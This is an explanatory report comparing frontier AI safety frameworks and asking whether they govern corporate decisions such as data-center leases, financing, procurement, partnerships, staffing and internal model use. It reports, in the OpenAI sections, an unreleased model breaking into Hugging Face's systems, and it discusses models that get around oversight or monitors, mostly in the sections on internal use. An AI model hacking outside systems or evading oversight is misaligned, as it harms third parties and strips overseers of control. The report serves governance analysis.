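# Which corporate decisions frontier safety frameworks should govern beyond training and deployment

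## What frontier safety frameworks are and what triggers them

A frontier safety framework is a set of rules that an AI company publishes for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, while OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

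Most of these rules cover developing and deploying models. But companies make other decisions that affect the same risks, such as borrowing money, renting data centers, buying software, signing contracts with partners, and hiring and dismissing staff. Whether a framework should also govern those decisions depends partly on how existing frameworks work and what triggers them.

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company said the most notable part of its policy was a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks soon after. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised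 to publish their own frameworks under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; full text in AGORA), and four more joined later. According to Anthropic (2026), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act have begun to require such frameworks.

### The if-then mechanism

Frontier safety frameworks grew out of a conditional promise, which the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) states as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the company delays deployment or development until they are. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can all accept this approach, because it requires little more than testing until dangerous capabilities appear.

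A company carries out the promise in six steps, the first of which is to name a severe risk. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features that make a risk suitable for inclusion in a framework. The model must add something that existing tools, such as search engines, do not provide. The harm must be very large, there must be a credible path to it, and the harm must be one that could happen too fast to stop or be impossible to reverse. Three areas in the members' frameworks meet this description: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves.

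A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger protection. The Carnegie Endowment's example is a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In the notes to that example, the person might have a college education but no relevant expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and a better than 10 percent chance of success with the model's help.

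The company then tests the model against the threshold. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and ask them to build the weapon, but nobody can responsibly do that. Testers instead use laboratory work of similar difficulty on harmless materials or, more often, written questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails the easy questions is probably far from the threshold, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the model has reached it. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. In such unclear cases, Anthropic applied the stricter protections as a precaution.

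These protections are safeguards, meaning measures that lower risk. Some apply to the use of the model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring for misuse. Others protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and train away its refusals, so even a perfect filter can't prevent misuse after a theft. The Carnegie Endowment therefore attaches two conditions to its example. The company may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the dangerous advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve published policies and security for weights in eleven.

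After applying safeguards, the company judges the residual risk, which is the risk that remains. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as a second threshold, after the capability threshold. A model crosses the capability threshold if it could enable extreme harm if nothing stood in the way. The company then judges whether the model is acceptable given its abilities, the strength of the safeguards and the resilience of society. This judgment also depends on the baseline, which can be a fixed past date or what rival models already make possible. The Forum warns that using rival models as the baseline invites "risk creep", in which many small increases, each tolerable alone, add up to a large one.

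Last, the company decides whether to continue. METR proposed in 2023 that a developer that can't prevent misuse of a model with bioweapons abilities should not deploy it, even inside the company. If the developer can't protect the model's weights, it should secure them as well as it can and build no more such models until its security improves. Under the Carnegie Endowment's stricter version, a developer that can't protect the weights should not even store the model. Both proposals allow an exception for a company whose less careful rivals are pressing ahead. METR adds that a company using the exception should tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling is no longer safe.

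Anthropic has since loosened the scheme. In February 2026 it separated the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from a stricter list it recommends to the whole industry. It attributed the change to ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the highest levels that one company could hardly meet alone.

### Risks, decisions and events

Any framework has to specify which risks it covers, which decisions it covers, and which events oblige the company to act. These are easy to confuse because a typical commitment combines all three, for example that the company will not deploy a model without safeguards if tests show it can help make a biological weapon. Here the risk is biological weapons, the decision is deployment, and the event is a test result. The risks, decisions and models that a framework explicitly covers are its scope, and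 the event that obliges the company to act is its trigger.

Adding risks to a framework does not increase the number of decisions it governs. According to METR's comparison, Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats, while Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation and models whose aims diverge from those of their developers. A company could add ten risks to its framework and still consult it only when it is about to train or release a model.

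Published policies mostly govern decisions about the model itself. METR counted nine that set conditions for halting deployment and eight that set conditions for halting development. An example framework from METR (2025) allows a model to be developed, put on the market or used only when the risk is acceptable. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of practices from the months when the first frameworks appeared, covers somewhat more decisions, including the choice of training data and the level of security a model needs during development. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, deals with safeguards on models and systems and leaves out organizational security, risk governance and safety culture. This is only one report, and the members' frameworks do contain some rules on governance, but its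 scope shows how readily people in the field separate the protection of a model from the conduct of the company that owns it.

Triggers vary more than the if-then formula suggests, though the usual one is a capability threshold. The UK government's document also proposes reassessing risk when a company fine-tunes a model (trains it further for some purpose), when the model gains access to new tools, or when new information casts doubt on the earlier assessment. The Seoul commitments, as AGORA reproduces them, let companies define thresholds by the safeguards in place and the deployment setting as well as by capability. A framework can also require a review every few months, whatever has happened.

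A decision can fall within a framework's scope without triggering anything. Nearly every policy has rules on the security of model weights, so the choice of a data center is at least partly in scope, but signing the lease may not require anyone to reassess anything. A framework may also call for a new assessment when the company has decided nothing, for example if outsiders discover a new way to get around a model's refusals.

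### Five decisions that leave the model unchanged

Five kinds of corporate decision raise this problem, because each can change the danger while the weights stay exactly as they were.

- Financing can make a pause unaffordable, for instance through a compute commitment, a contract to buy computing capacity over future years that is often payable whether or not the company uses it.
- Infrastructure settles who can reach the weights, physically or over a network, and so how hard they are to steal.
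- Procurement of software, equipment or contract labor can give a supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, a way into the company's own.
- Partnerships can put the same model in front of new users, with weaker filters or for purposes that the original review did not consider.
- Hiring, together with pay and dismissals, determines how many people have access to dangerous systems and whether enough skilled staff remain to run the safeguards.

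The early documents cover parts of this. The companies that signed in Seoul promised to give their safety work sufficient resources and to invest in protection against insider threats, which come from people with authorized access to a company's systems. The Carnegie Endowment quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and safety teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" for a reasonable chance of having the stricter safeguards ready in time. The UK government extended security to the underlying infrastructure and the supply chain, and suggested that companies prepare for a pause by warning customers that they might lose access. That advice comes closest to addressing the financial problem, since it concerns what a company has already promised others by the time it needs to stop.

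In all these passages, money, staff and suppliers are conditions for carrying out a framework. A duty to review a particular loan, lease or dismissal before it takes effect would go further.

### An invented example: moving the weights

Suppose a company finds that its new model has crossed the threshold for biological weapons. It installs filters, keeps the weights in its own guarded data center, judges the residual risk acceptable and releases the model. Three months later it moves the weights to a cheaper rented site, where more people can enter the building and an outside firm controls the software updates. The weights themselves haven't changed, so the model would get the same score on every test.

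The table compares a rule that only a capability threshold can trigger with a rule that a change in safeguards can trigger too.

| Step | Result of the first review | Repeat after the move, if only capability is a trigger? | Repeat after the move, if a change in safeguards is also a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the risk | Biological weapons | No | No |
| Define the threshold | Useful help to a novice | No | No |
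| Test the model | Threshold crossed | No | No |
| Apply safeguards | Filters and a guarded site | No | Yes |
| Judge the residual risk | Acceptable | No | Yes |
| Decide whether to continue | Yes | No | Yes |

Skipping the first three steps does no harm, because their results would be the same. The move matters for the other three. The filters still work, but the protection against theft is weaker, and the judgment that the residual risk was acceptable relied on both. Under the capability rule, that judgment stands, and nobody has to look at the rented site, until the company builds a more capable model or this one crosses a higher threshold.

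The move might still break the rules. In the Carnegie Endowment's version, the storage condition applies for as long as the company holds the model, so a site that does not meet it would put the company in breach from the first day. The rule covers the decision, but no event triggers a check, so the breach could go unnoticed until somebody happened to ask.

A calendar trigger would catch the move, but late. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a Risk Report, a published assessment of the risks of its "models and actions", every three to six months. Each report must describe noteworthy changes in safeguards since the last one. The policy also assigns review of major contracts to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, and a lease of this size might well count as a major contract. If it did not, the weights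 could sit at the weaker site for months before the change appeared in a report, and the company could not recall weights that someone had copied in the meantime.

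## Which decisions the companies' own documents cover

Whether a real company would have to review a move like this one depends on the wording of its framework, and companies revise that wording often. Anthropic has published nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest on December 2. Google, which owns DeepMind, published version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework on April 17, 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 the company added a Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements.

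The four documents differ in how much they take in besides models, with Google's at the narrow end and Anthropic's at the wide one.

### Google: scope by capability

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models". Google leaves other risks to its AI Principles and general responsibility practices. Almost everything in the framework depends on two kinds of threshold. A Critical Capability Level is the smallest set of abilities with which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. These levels concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. A Tracked Capability Level, which Google added in version 3.1, is lower and marks risks that are significant but less than severe.

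Google assesses a new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Moving the weights to a cheaper data center or contracting to supply an existing model to a new customer would not meet these conditions, because neither makes the model more capable.

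The framework's security rules would still apply to the weights after the move. Once a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google must give its weights the recommended level of protection or judge that another level is adequate. One reason it lists for judging a level adequate is that it matches the protection of other models with similar capabilities. The move could therefore comply if rival developers kept comparable models at sites no safer than the rented one.

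Google treats any model below the thresholds as acceptable for further development and deployment, reasoning that a model without the necessary abilities can't contribute much to a catastrophe. This is hard to fault for a single model, provided the tests are accurate, but corporate decisions often outlast models. A company might sign a ten-year lease or lay off part of its security staff while its best model is harmless, and still be bound by the lease or short of staff when a later model crosses a threshold.

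Google's more recent publications take the same approach. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google tightened security for certain capabilities and added tracked levels below the critical ones for weapons and misalignment. Both changes affect what Google must do at a given capability level, but not which corporate decisions it must review. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety and security report, assesses the model one risk domain at a time, with separate findings on critical and tracked levels for weapons of mass destruction.

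### OpenAI: a voluntary framework and a legal one

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. Such a report lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, and an estimate of the risk that remains. OpenAI's examples of covered deployments include every frontier model it plans to release and any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only its own staff use it. They also include significant changes to an existing model's deployment conditions, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if those changes make the old reports no longer reasonably applicable.

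The rule on changed conditions makes OpenAI's scope wider than Google's, because a model can be reviewed again even if its capabilities haven't changed. A partnership that gave new users access with weaker filters would probably qualify. A data center lease is a less clear case. Few people would call it a deployment condition, but a Safeguards Report relies on security controls as well as filters, so an employee could argue that weaker security at the data center had made the report obsolete. A loan or a stock offering would not qualify on any natural reading.

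OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two threshold levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs security controls during development and adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, pointed out that the response to that level was still unspecified.

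In August 2026, before the update was ready, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Some Astra training continued in environments that met new security requirements, so OpenAI was in effect writing the missing standard while developing the model.

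Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to codify this.

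The Astra episode is a well-documented case of a capability threshold forcing a company to act, and much of the resulting work was on infrastructure. OpenAI isolated risky research workloads from the internet and expanded its monitoring, which required computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored activity used. It also wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current framework, one that covers training and research environments as well as deployment. The approach it described does not cover contracts, loans or staffing.

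OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of the one OpenAI maintains under the EU code of practice. Its scope therefore follows the legal definitions of covered models. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal use. It also covers smaller harms, with a cutoff of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework is concerned with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation as a risk category, while the Preparedness Framework leaves persuasion to OpenAI's other policies.

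OpenAI reserves the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law, and can apply it to models below a legal size threshold. The two documents thus differ in which risks and models they cover. Neither has a scope clause that mentions financing, purchasing or staffing.

One requirement in the legal document could apply to some corporate decisions. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI must update its Model Report, the record of its risk assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds. An increase in capability, a riskier use or a serious incident could prompt an update. So could the move to a rented site, if someone at OpenAI realized that the report had relied on the old site's security. As a backup, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. But it does not consider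 an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, so the move alone would not lead to an update at that review.

Both OpenAI documents have security provisions that affect suppliers, buildings and staff. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists inspections of hosting sites and the screening and training of employees and contractors as examples of existing measures. The *Preparedness Framework* has more specific requirements. For models at the High level, OpenAI must vet and continuously monitor its suppliers, and more than one person should approve a change to critical infrastructure. These provisions are phrased as requirements, but they appear in an appendix that OpenAI introduces as illustrative, so it is unclear how firmly they bind the company.

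The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only specific, named threats that OpenAI can measure. Measurability is one of the five criteria a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it closely. The objection is about risks, but it also bears on why the framework doesn't cover more corporate decisions, since no test comparable to those for whether a model finds software flaws can establish whether a compute commitment has made a company less willing to stop.

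### Anthropic: models and actions

Several clauses of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) apply to more than developing and deploying models. The broadest requires Risk Reports to cover Anthropic's "models and actions" as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The changelog uses "models and activities" instead, and the policy defines neither term.

On a broad reading, signing a hosting contract is an action, and a Risk Report must cover it if it affects catastrophic risk. The list of required contents favors a narrower reading. Anthropic must provide evaluations and safeguards for each released model and for certain models it uses internally, but financing or staffing would fit only under a catch-all item for other considerations material to the analysis. Even on the broad reading, this clause only requires the company to report on its actions afterwards, not to get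 permission before it acts.

Under a related but stronger clause, Anthropic must either keep to the safeguards as its Risk Reports describe them or track and report noteworthy departures. The company should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. The clause would apply to the rented data center from the day of the move, whatever the model's capabilities, but it still relies on Anthropic to notice the problem and judge it fairly. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but cautioned that they rest largely on self-reporting.

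### The contract-review duty

One of the Responsible Scaling Officer's six listed duties is to review contracts for consistency with the policy. The only example Anthropic gives is a deployment partnership. At a minimum, then, someone at the company has to read its most important partnership agreements with the policy in mind. Neither Google's scope and risk rules nor OpenAI's two documents contain a similar duty.

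The policy does not define the "major" contracts that the officer reviews, so it is unclear whether a bond issue or a purchase of monitoring software would count. It also sets no deadline, so a review after signing would comply. It is also unclear whether the officer can block a contract. The same list of duties has the officer "approving" decisions to develop or deploy models but only "reviewing" contracts, which suggests that the chief executive can sign a contract over the officer's objection.

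The standard of review limits the duty further, since a contract only has to be consistent with the policy. Consistency is fairly easy to judge for a partnership that would give customers a model without its usual filters, because Anthropic promises in the policy to maintain those filters. It is harder to judge for a large compute commitment. Version 3.4 has no counterpart to a 2023 clause on the company's finances. In it, Anthropic does promise to delay development in particular circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. An officer could reasonably object to a contract that made such a delay unaffordable, but would have to infer that objection from the policy, which doesn't state it.

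The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the results of a contract review, or even to confirm that one took place. Risk Reports may omit details about the organizations Anthropic works with, and the accepted reasons for redaction include a contract's confidentiality clause. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists, so readers might know that something was missing but not which contract it concerned. A third-party review of the policy's main procedural commitments, which Anthropic commissions about once a year, offers the best chance of an outside check. The reviewer could ask whether the officer had examined a particular agreement, but would not judge whether the agreement was wise, because the review covers procedure and not outcomes.

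### Resources and staff

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also oversees the implementation of the policy, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". At OpenAI, the chief executive or their designee is responsible for resourcing the Preparedness Framework. This puts the duty on the person who controls the money, but that person also has the most reasons to spend it elsewhere. Anthropic's officer is in a better position to notice a shortage but may not be able to fix it.

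Neither company sets a minimum budget or number of staff, which makes a breach hard to identify. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI replied that the team remained. Even if the newspaper was right, OpenAI could argue that other teams were doing the same work and that the framework had enough resources.

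Anthropic's rule on employee agreements is much easier to check, because anyone who holds an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of an employer, can compare it with the policy line by line. The company may not impose these clauses in a way that could discourage employees, job candidates or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Any agreement with such a clause must leave the signer free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. The policy does not list contractors among the people it protects.

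Anthropic must also let staff report suspected violations anonymously, protect them from retaliation and update its board on the reports every quarter. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised procedure that adds a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. An employee unsure about a contract or a budget cut could use it. OpenAI's staff can also raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework, through a separate company policy. Apart from the protection against retaliation, none of this restricts whom Anthropic or OpenAI may hire or dismiss, or how much they pay staff.

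Anthropic says it leaves other matters out to keep the policy focused on its most central measures against catastrophic risk. It handles other harms under its Usage Policy and legal duties in separate documents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company also plans to write a policy framework on the speed of AI research, because rules against deploying dangerous models may not be enough. Since computing power and staff largely determine that speed, the framework might have to address spending and hiring more directly than the current policy does.

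### The five kinds of decision compared

In the table, "rule" means the document names this kind of decision and requires a specific step. "Touched" means a clause about something else, usually security or governance, affects the decision. The Google column covers the framework's scope and its process for managing risk.

| Decision | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google, Frontier Safety Framework |
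|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financing | Touched: review of major contracts, oversight of resources | Touched: leadership must fund safeguards | Absent | Absent |
| Infrastructure | Touched: Risk Reports describe security | Touched: data center security, approval of system changes | Touched: access controls and inspections at hosting sites | Touched: security levels for weights |
| Procurement | Touched: review of major contracts, controls on outside software | Rule: vet and monitor suppliers (High models) | Touched: screening of contractors | Absent |
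| Partnerships | Rule: officer reviews major deployment partnerships | Touched: new deployment conditions can trigger review | Touched: riskier use can prompt a new report | Touched: first external release needs assessment |
| Hiring, pay and dismissal | Rule, for employment terms that silence safety concerns; retaliation barred | Touched: limits on staff access | Rule: screen and train staff | Touched: access management |

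Four of the twenty entries are rules, and each covers only part of its row. For instance, OpenAI vets suppliers for security, but this would not stop it from becoming too dependent on one supplier to cut the connection after a breach. Screening staff does not prevent layoffs on the team that runs the filters.

None of the four documents has a rule for decisions about infrastructure or financing. All four cover the security of infrastructure at length, so a badly protected site would probably conflict with something in each of them, but none requires a check before the company signs the lease. They barely mention financing. Their clauses on resources concern money for safeguards, and a company could fund its safeguards generously while taking on debts that it could repay only by continuously releasing new models.

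Companies can write more detailed rules for corporate decisions, as Anthropic has for one service it buys, the external review of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and nobody involved in the review may have a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. The reviewer's revenue should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has powers over Anthropic's board but no financial stake in the company, must approve the choice. The policy sets no comparable conditions for choosing a cloud provider.

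### Interpretation and exceptions

Because so many terms are undefined, it matters who interprets them. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer also carries out the policy and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. Staff who think the officer has misread the policy can report this, and at least one board member must receive any report about the officer.

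If it is unclear whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders that oversees the framework, makes the final determination. The clause refers only to models, so it does not settle who would decide whether a lease or a partnership was covered. The group also has limited independence, because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair, makes the final decision on every deployment and can act without the group. The board can reverse a decision, which makes it the only real check on the chief executive within the framework.

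In Google's framework, an "appropriate governance function" judges whether certain low-risk deployments may go ahead without the full assessment. Google can change who does such work without changing the framework's text. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, reported that from September 2026 about 90 specialists who assess the risks of Google's Gemini models would move from DeepMind to a division responsible for public policy and government relations. The move might make them more independent of the engineers whose models they judge, or more exposed to political concerns. A reorganization does not trigger an assessment, because it does not alter any model's capabilities.

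The exceptions in the frameworks mostly depend on low risk or on what competitors do. Google makes an exception to its assessment requirement for releases such as giving a model to a small number of trusted testers. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It must announce the adjustment, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's and conclude that overall risk will not meaningfully increase. Anthropic normally needs only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve a Risk Report. If the presence of rival models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve the report.

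None of these exceptions mentions commercial obligations. If a company had promised a partner a new model by a certain date, it could not cite the contract to justify skipping a required safeguard. But it could come under heavy pressure to judge the safeguard adequate. Anthropic's contract review gives the officer a chance to catch such a promise early, if the officer sees the agreement before the company signs it.

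Companies can also be stricter than their frameworks require, and outsiders may then struggle to tell whether a framework rule prompted a decision. In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Eleven days later, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). But Anthropic had clarified in April that it may pause whenever it thinks appropriate, including in circumstances the policy does not list, so the pause does not prove that a trigger in the policy required it.

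### Amendments

Every company can change its own framework, but the procedures differ. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation to the leadership, which decides. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. Material changes to that framework go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI must publish its reasons within 30 days of an update.

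Anthropic's log shows how amendments can affect compliance. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its policy's three-month deadline. At the same time, it published a new version of the policy that extended the interval to six months. The company argued, plausibly, that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, and it judged that the delay had posed minimal risk. Still, a rule puts less pressure on a company than its wording suggests if the company can rewrite it soon after missing it.

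Small changes of wording can also alter what a framework protects against. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer required it to protect its model weights from sophisticated insiders, a category whose boundaries are now in dispute. The amendment did not change any capability threshold.

None of the four amendments to Anthropic's policy since the February 2026 rewrite has added a new kind of corporate decision. In April Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report. But in July it reduced the guaranteed audience for fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

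Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company does not regard as hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original text and target date of each goal that Anthropic has completed or substantially changed. One goal was to build an internal system that would be as good at getting around Anthropic's safeguards as the people who earn rewards for doing so through its bug bounty program. Anthropic finished it on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, and removed it from the roadmap on October 19. This record lets outsiders check whether the company met or abandoned a goal, but there is no equivalent for the contract-review duty.

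## What laws require, and how internal use came to be covered

Since 2023, companies have expanded their frameworks to cover internal use, a decision that the early documents largely left out. Internal use means running a model inside the company that made it, whether or not the company ever releases it. The term covers both an engineer's coding assistant and a group of AI agents running experiments for the next model.

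Early frameworks concentrated on release because outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach. But a model that writes security software or does AI research could weaken the company's own safeguards, or speed up the development of its successors, before anyone outside has seen it. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased, so a rule triggered only by release would not have applied to it.

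### Google: from "large scale" to "high-risk"

Version 3.0 of Google's framework, from September 2025, required adequate misuse filters and similar safeguards for models that could help someone carry out an attack, but only before Google released those models outside the company. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the requirement also applied to "large scale internal deployment".

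In version 3.1, Google changed this phrase to "high-risk internal deployment" and defined it in a new glossary as use by its own employees "with the potential to enable severe threat scenarios". The glossary's examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. Coverage now depends on the purpose of the use and not its size, so it probably includes a team of five that lets a model rebuild the company's access controls but not fifty thousand employees who use the same model to draft emails.

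Google's governance function must judge the residual risk acceptable before any high-risk internal deployment of a model that has reached one of the thresholds for AI research or misalignment. Version 3.1 of the framework also has a lower threshold for models that can work out details of their own situation and get around basic oversight. Google must periodically assess the risk from these models, including from high-risk internal use, and add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable. In version 3.0, Google described its approach to misalignment as exploratory and set no criteria for accepting the risk.

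Google's safeguards against misuse still apply only to external deployment, and this is more explicit in version 3.1 of its framework than in the previous version. Google reasons that baseline controls such as background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by insiders. Staff screening is therefore the main protection against an employee who wants to misuse a dangerous model, but the framework does not include hiring among the decisions to review.

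The timing of Google's reviews leaves two gaps. Google ties its full capability assessment to a model's first external release, so a model it never releases might not get one, though the company also runs lighter checks after rounds of training. The second gap is in the first threshold for AI research, which a model reaches when it has "been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. A model must already have been used to reach this threshold, most likely inside Google, so the use that the rule is meant to control starts before the rule applies. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, which may give some warning.

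### Anthropic's 30-day rule and OpenAI's narrower wording

Anthropic's 2024 framework already covered internal use, but less strictly than general release. The safeguards on publicly available models had to withstand intensive attempts to break them, while access controls and monitoring were enough for internal use. According to GovAI, in February 2026 the company extended its Risk Reports to internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

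The current policy adds a deadline by requiring Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses much greater risks than any model it has publicly analyzed. For internal use, only risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings and from automated research count. Risks from chemical or biological weapons can require such an analysis only when a model is released publicly, so Anthropic distinguishes misuse from other dangers much as Google does.

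The 30 days run from the company's determination, not from the first day of use. The policy sets no deadline for that determination, and the model can keep running in the meantime. Anthropic has less room for judgment about one kind of use, because its Risk Reports must cover any model it deploys internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Each report must also explain how the company decided to deploy such models since the last report, and whether those decisions still look reasonable. Google requires approval beforehand but promises little public disclosure, while Anthropic must explain its decisions publicly afterwards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must also approve "relevant" deployment decisions, which could include internal ones.

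OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers some AI agents that only its own staff use. OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, is narrower. OpenAI applies it to released models and "in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms", but does not specify the cases. On a literal reading, the document would cover an internal model that evaded its monitors, but not one that obediently helped its developers build something dangerous.

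### California's SB 53

This wording comes from a California law, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law's main duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, two of which involve internal use.

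The law requires a company to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally", but does not define "extensively". The company must also describe how it manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including, for example, the risk that a model gets around oversight. That appears to be the only internal risk in OpenAI's document. OpenAI could reply that the law requires a company only to describe its approach, however narrow it is.

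The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. An August 2025 outline of the bill in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025) has the heading "Internal use assessment publication", which suggests that an earlier draft would have made these assessments public. Under the final law they are confidential and exempt from public records requests. SB 53 otherwise relies more on public disclosure than European law does, since the EU has companies report directly to regulators, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) pointed out. For internal use, outsiders can read a company's general approach but not its findings.

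The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This clause covers theft by employees as well as by hackers. In the invented example of the rented data center, the company itself approved the transfer, so the clause would cover the new site's security but not the decision to move there. The law's definition of catastrophic risk is more relevant to that decision because it includes risks from the "storage" of a model. A company that took the definition seriously would have to consider where it keeps the weights, though nothing requires it to do so before signing a lease.

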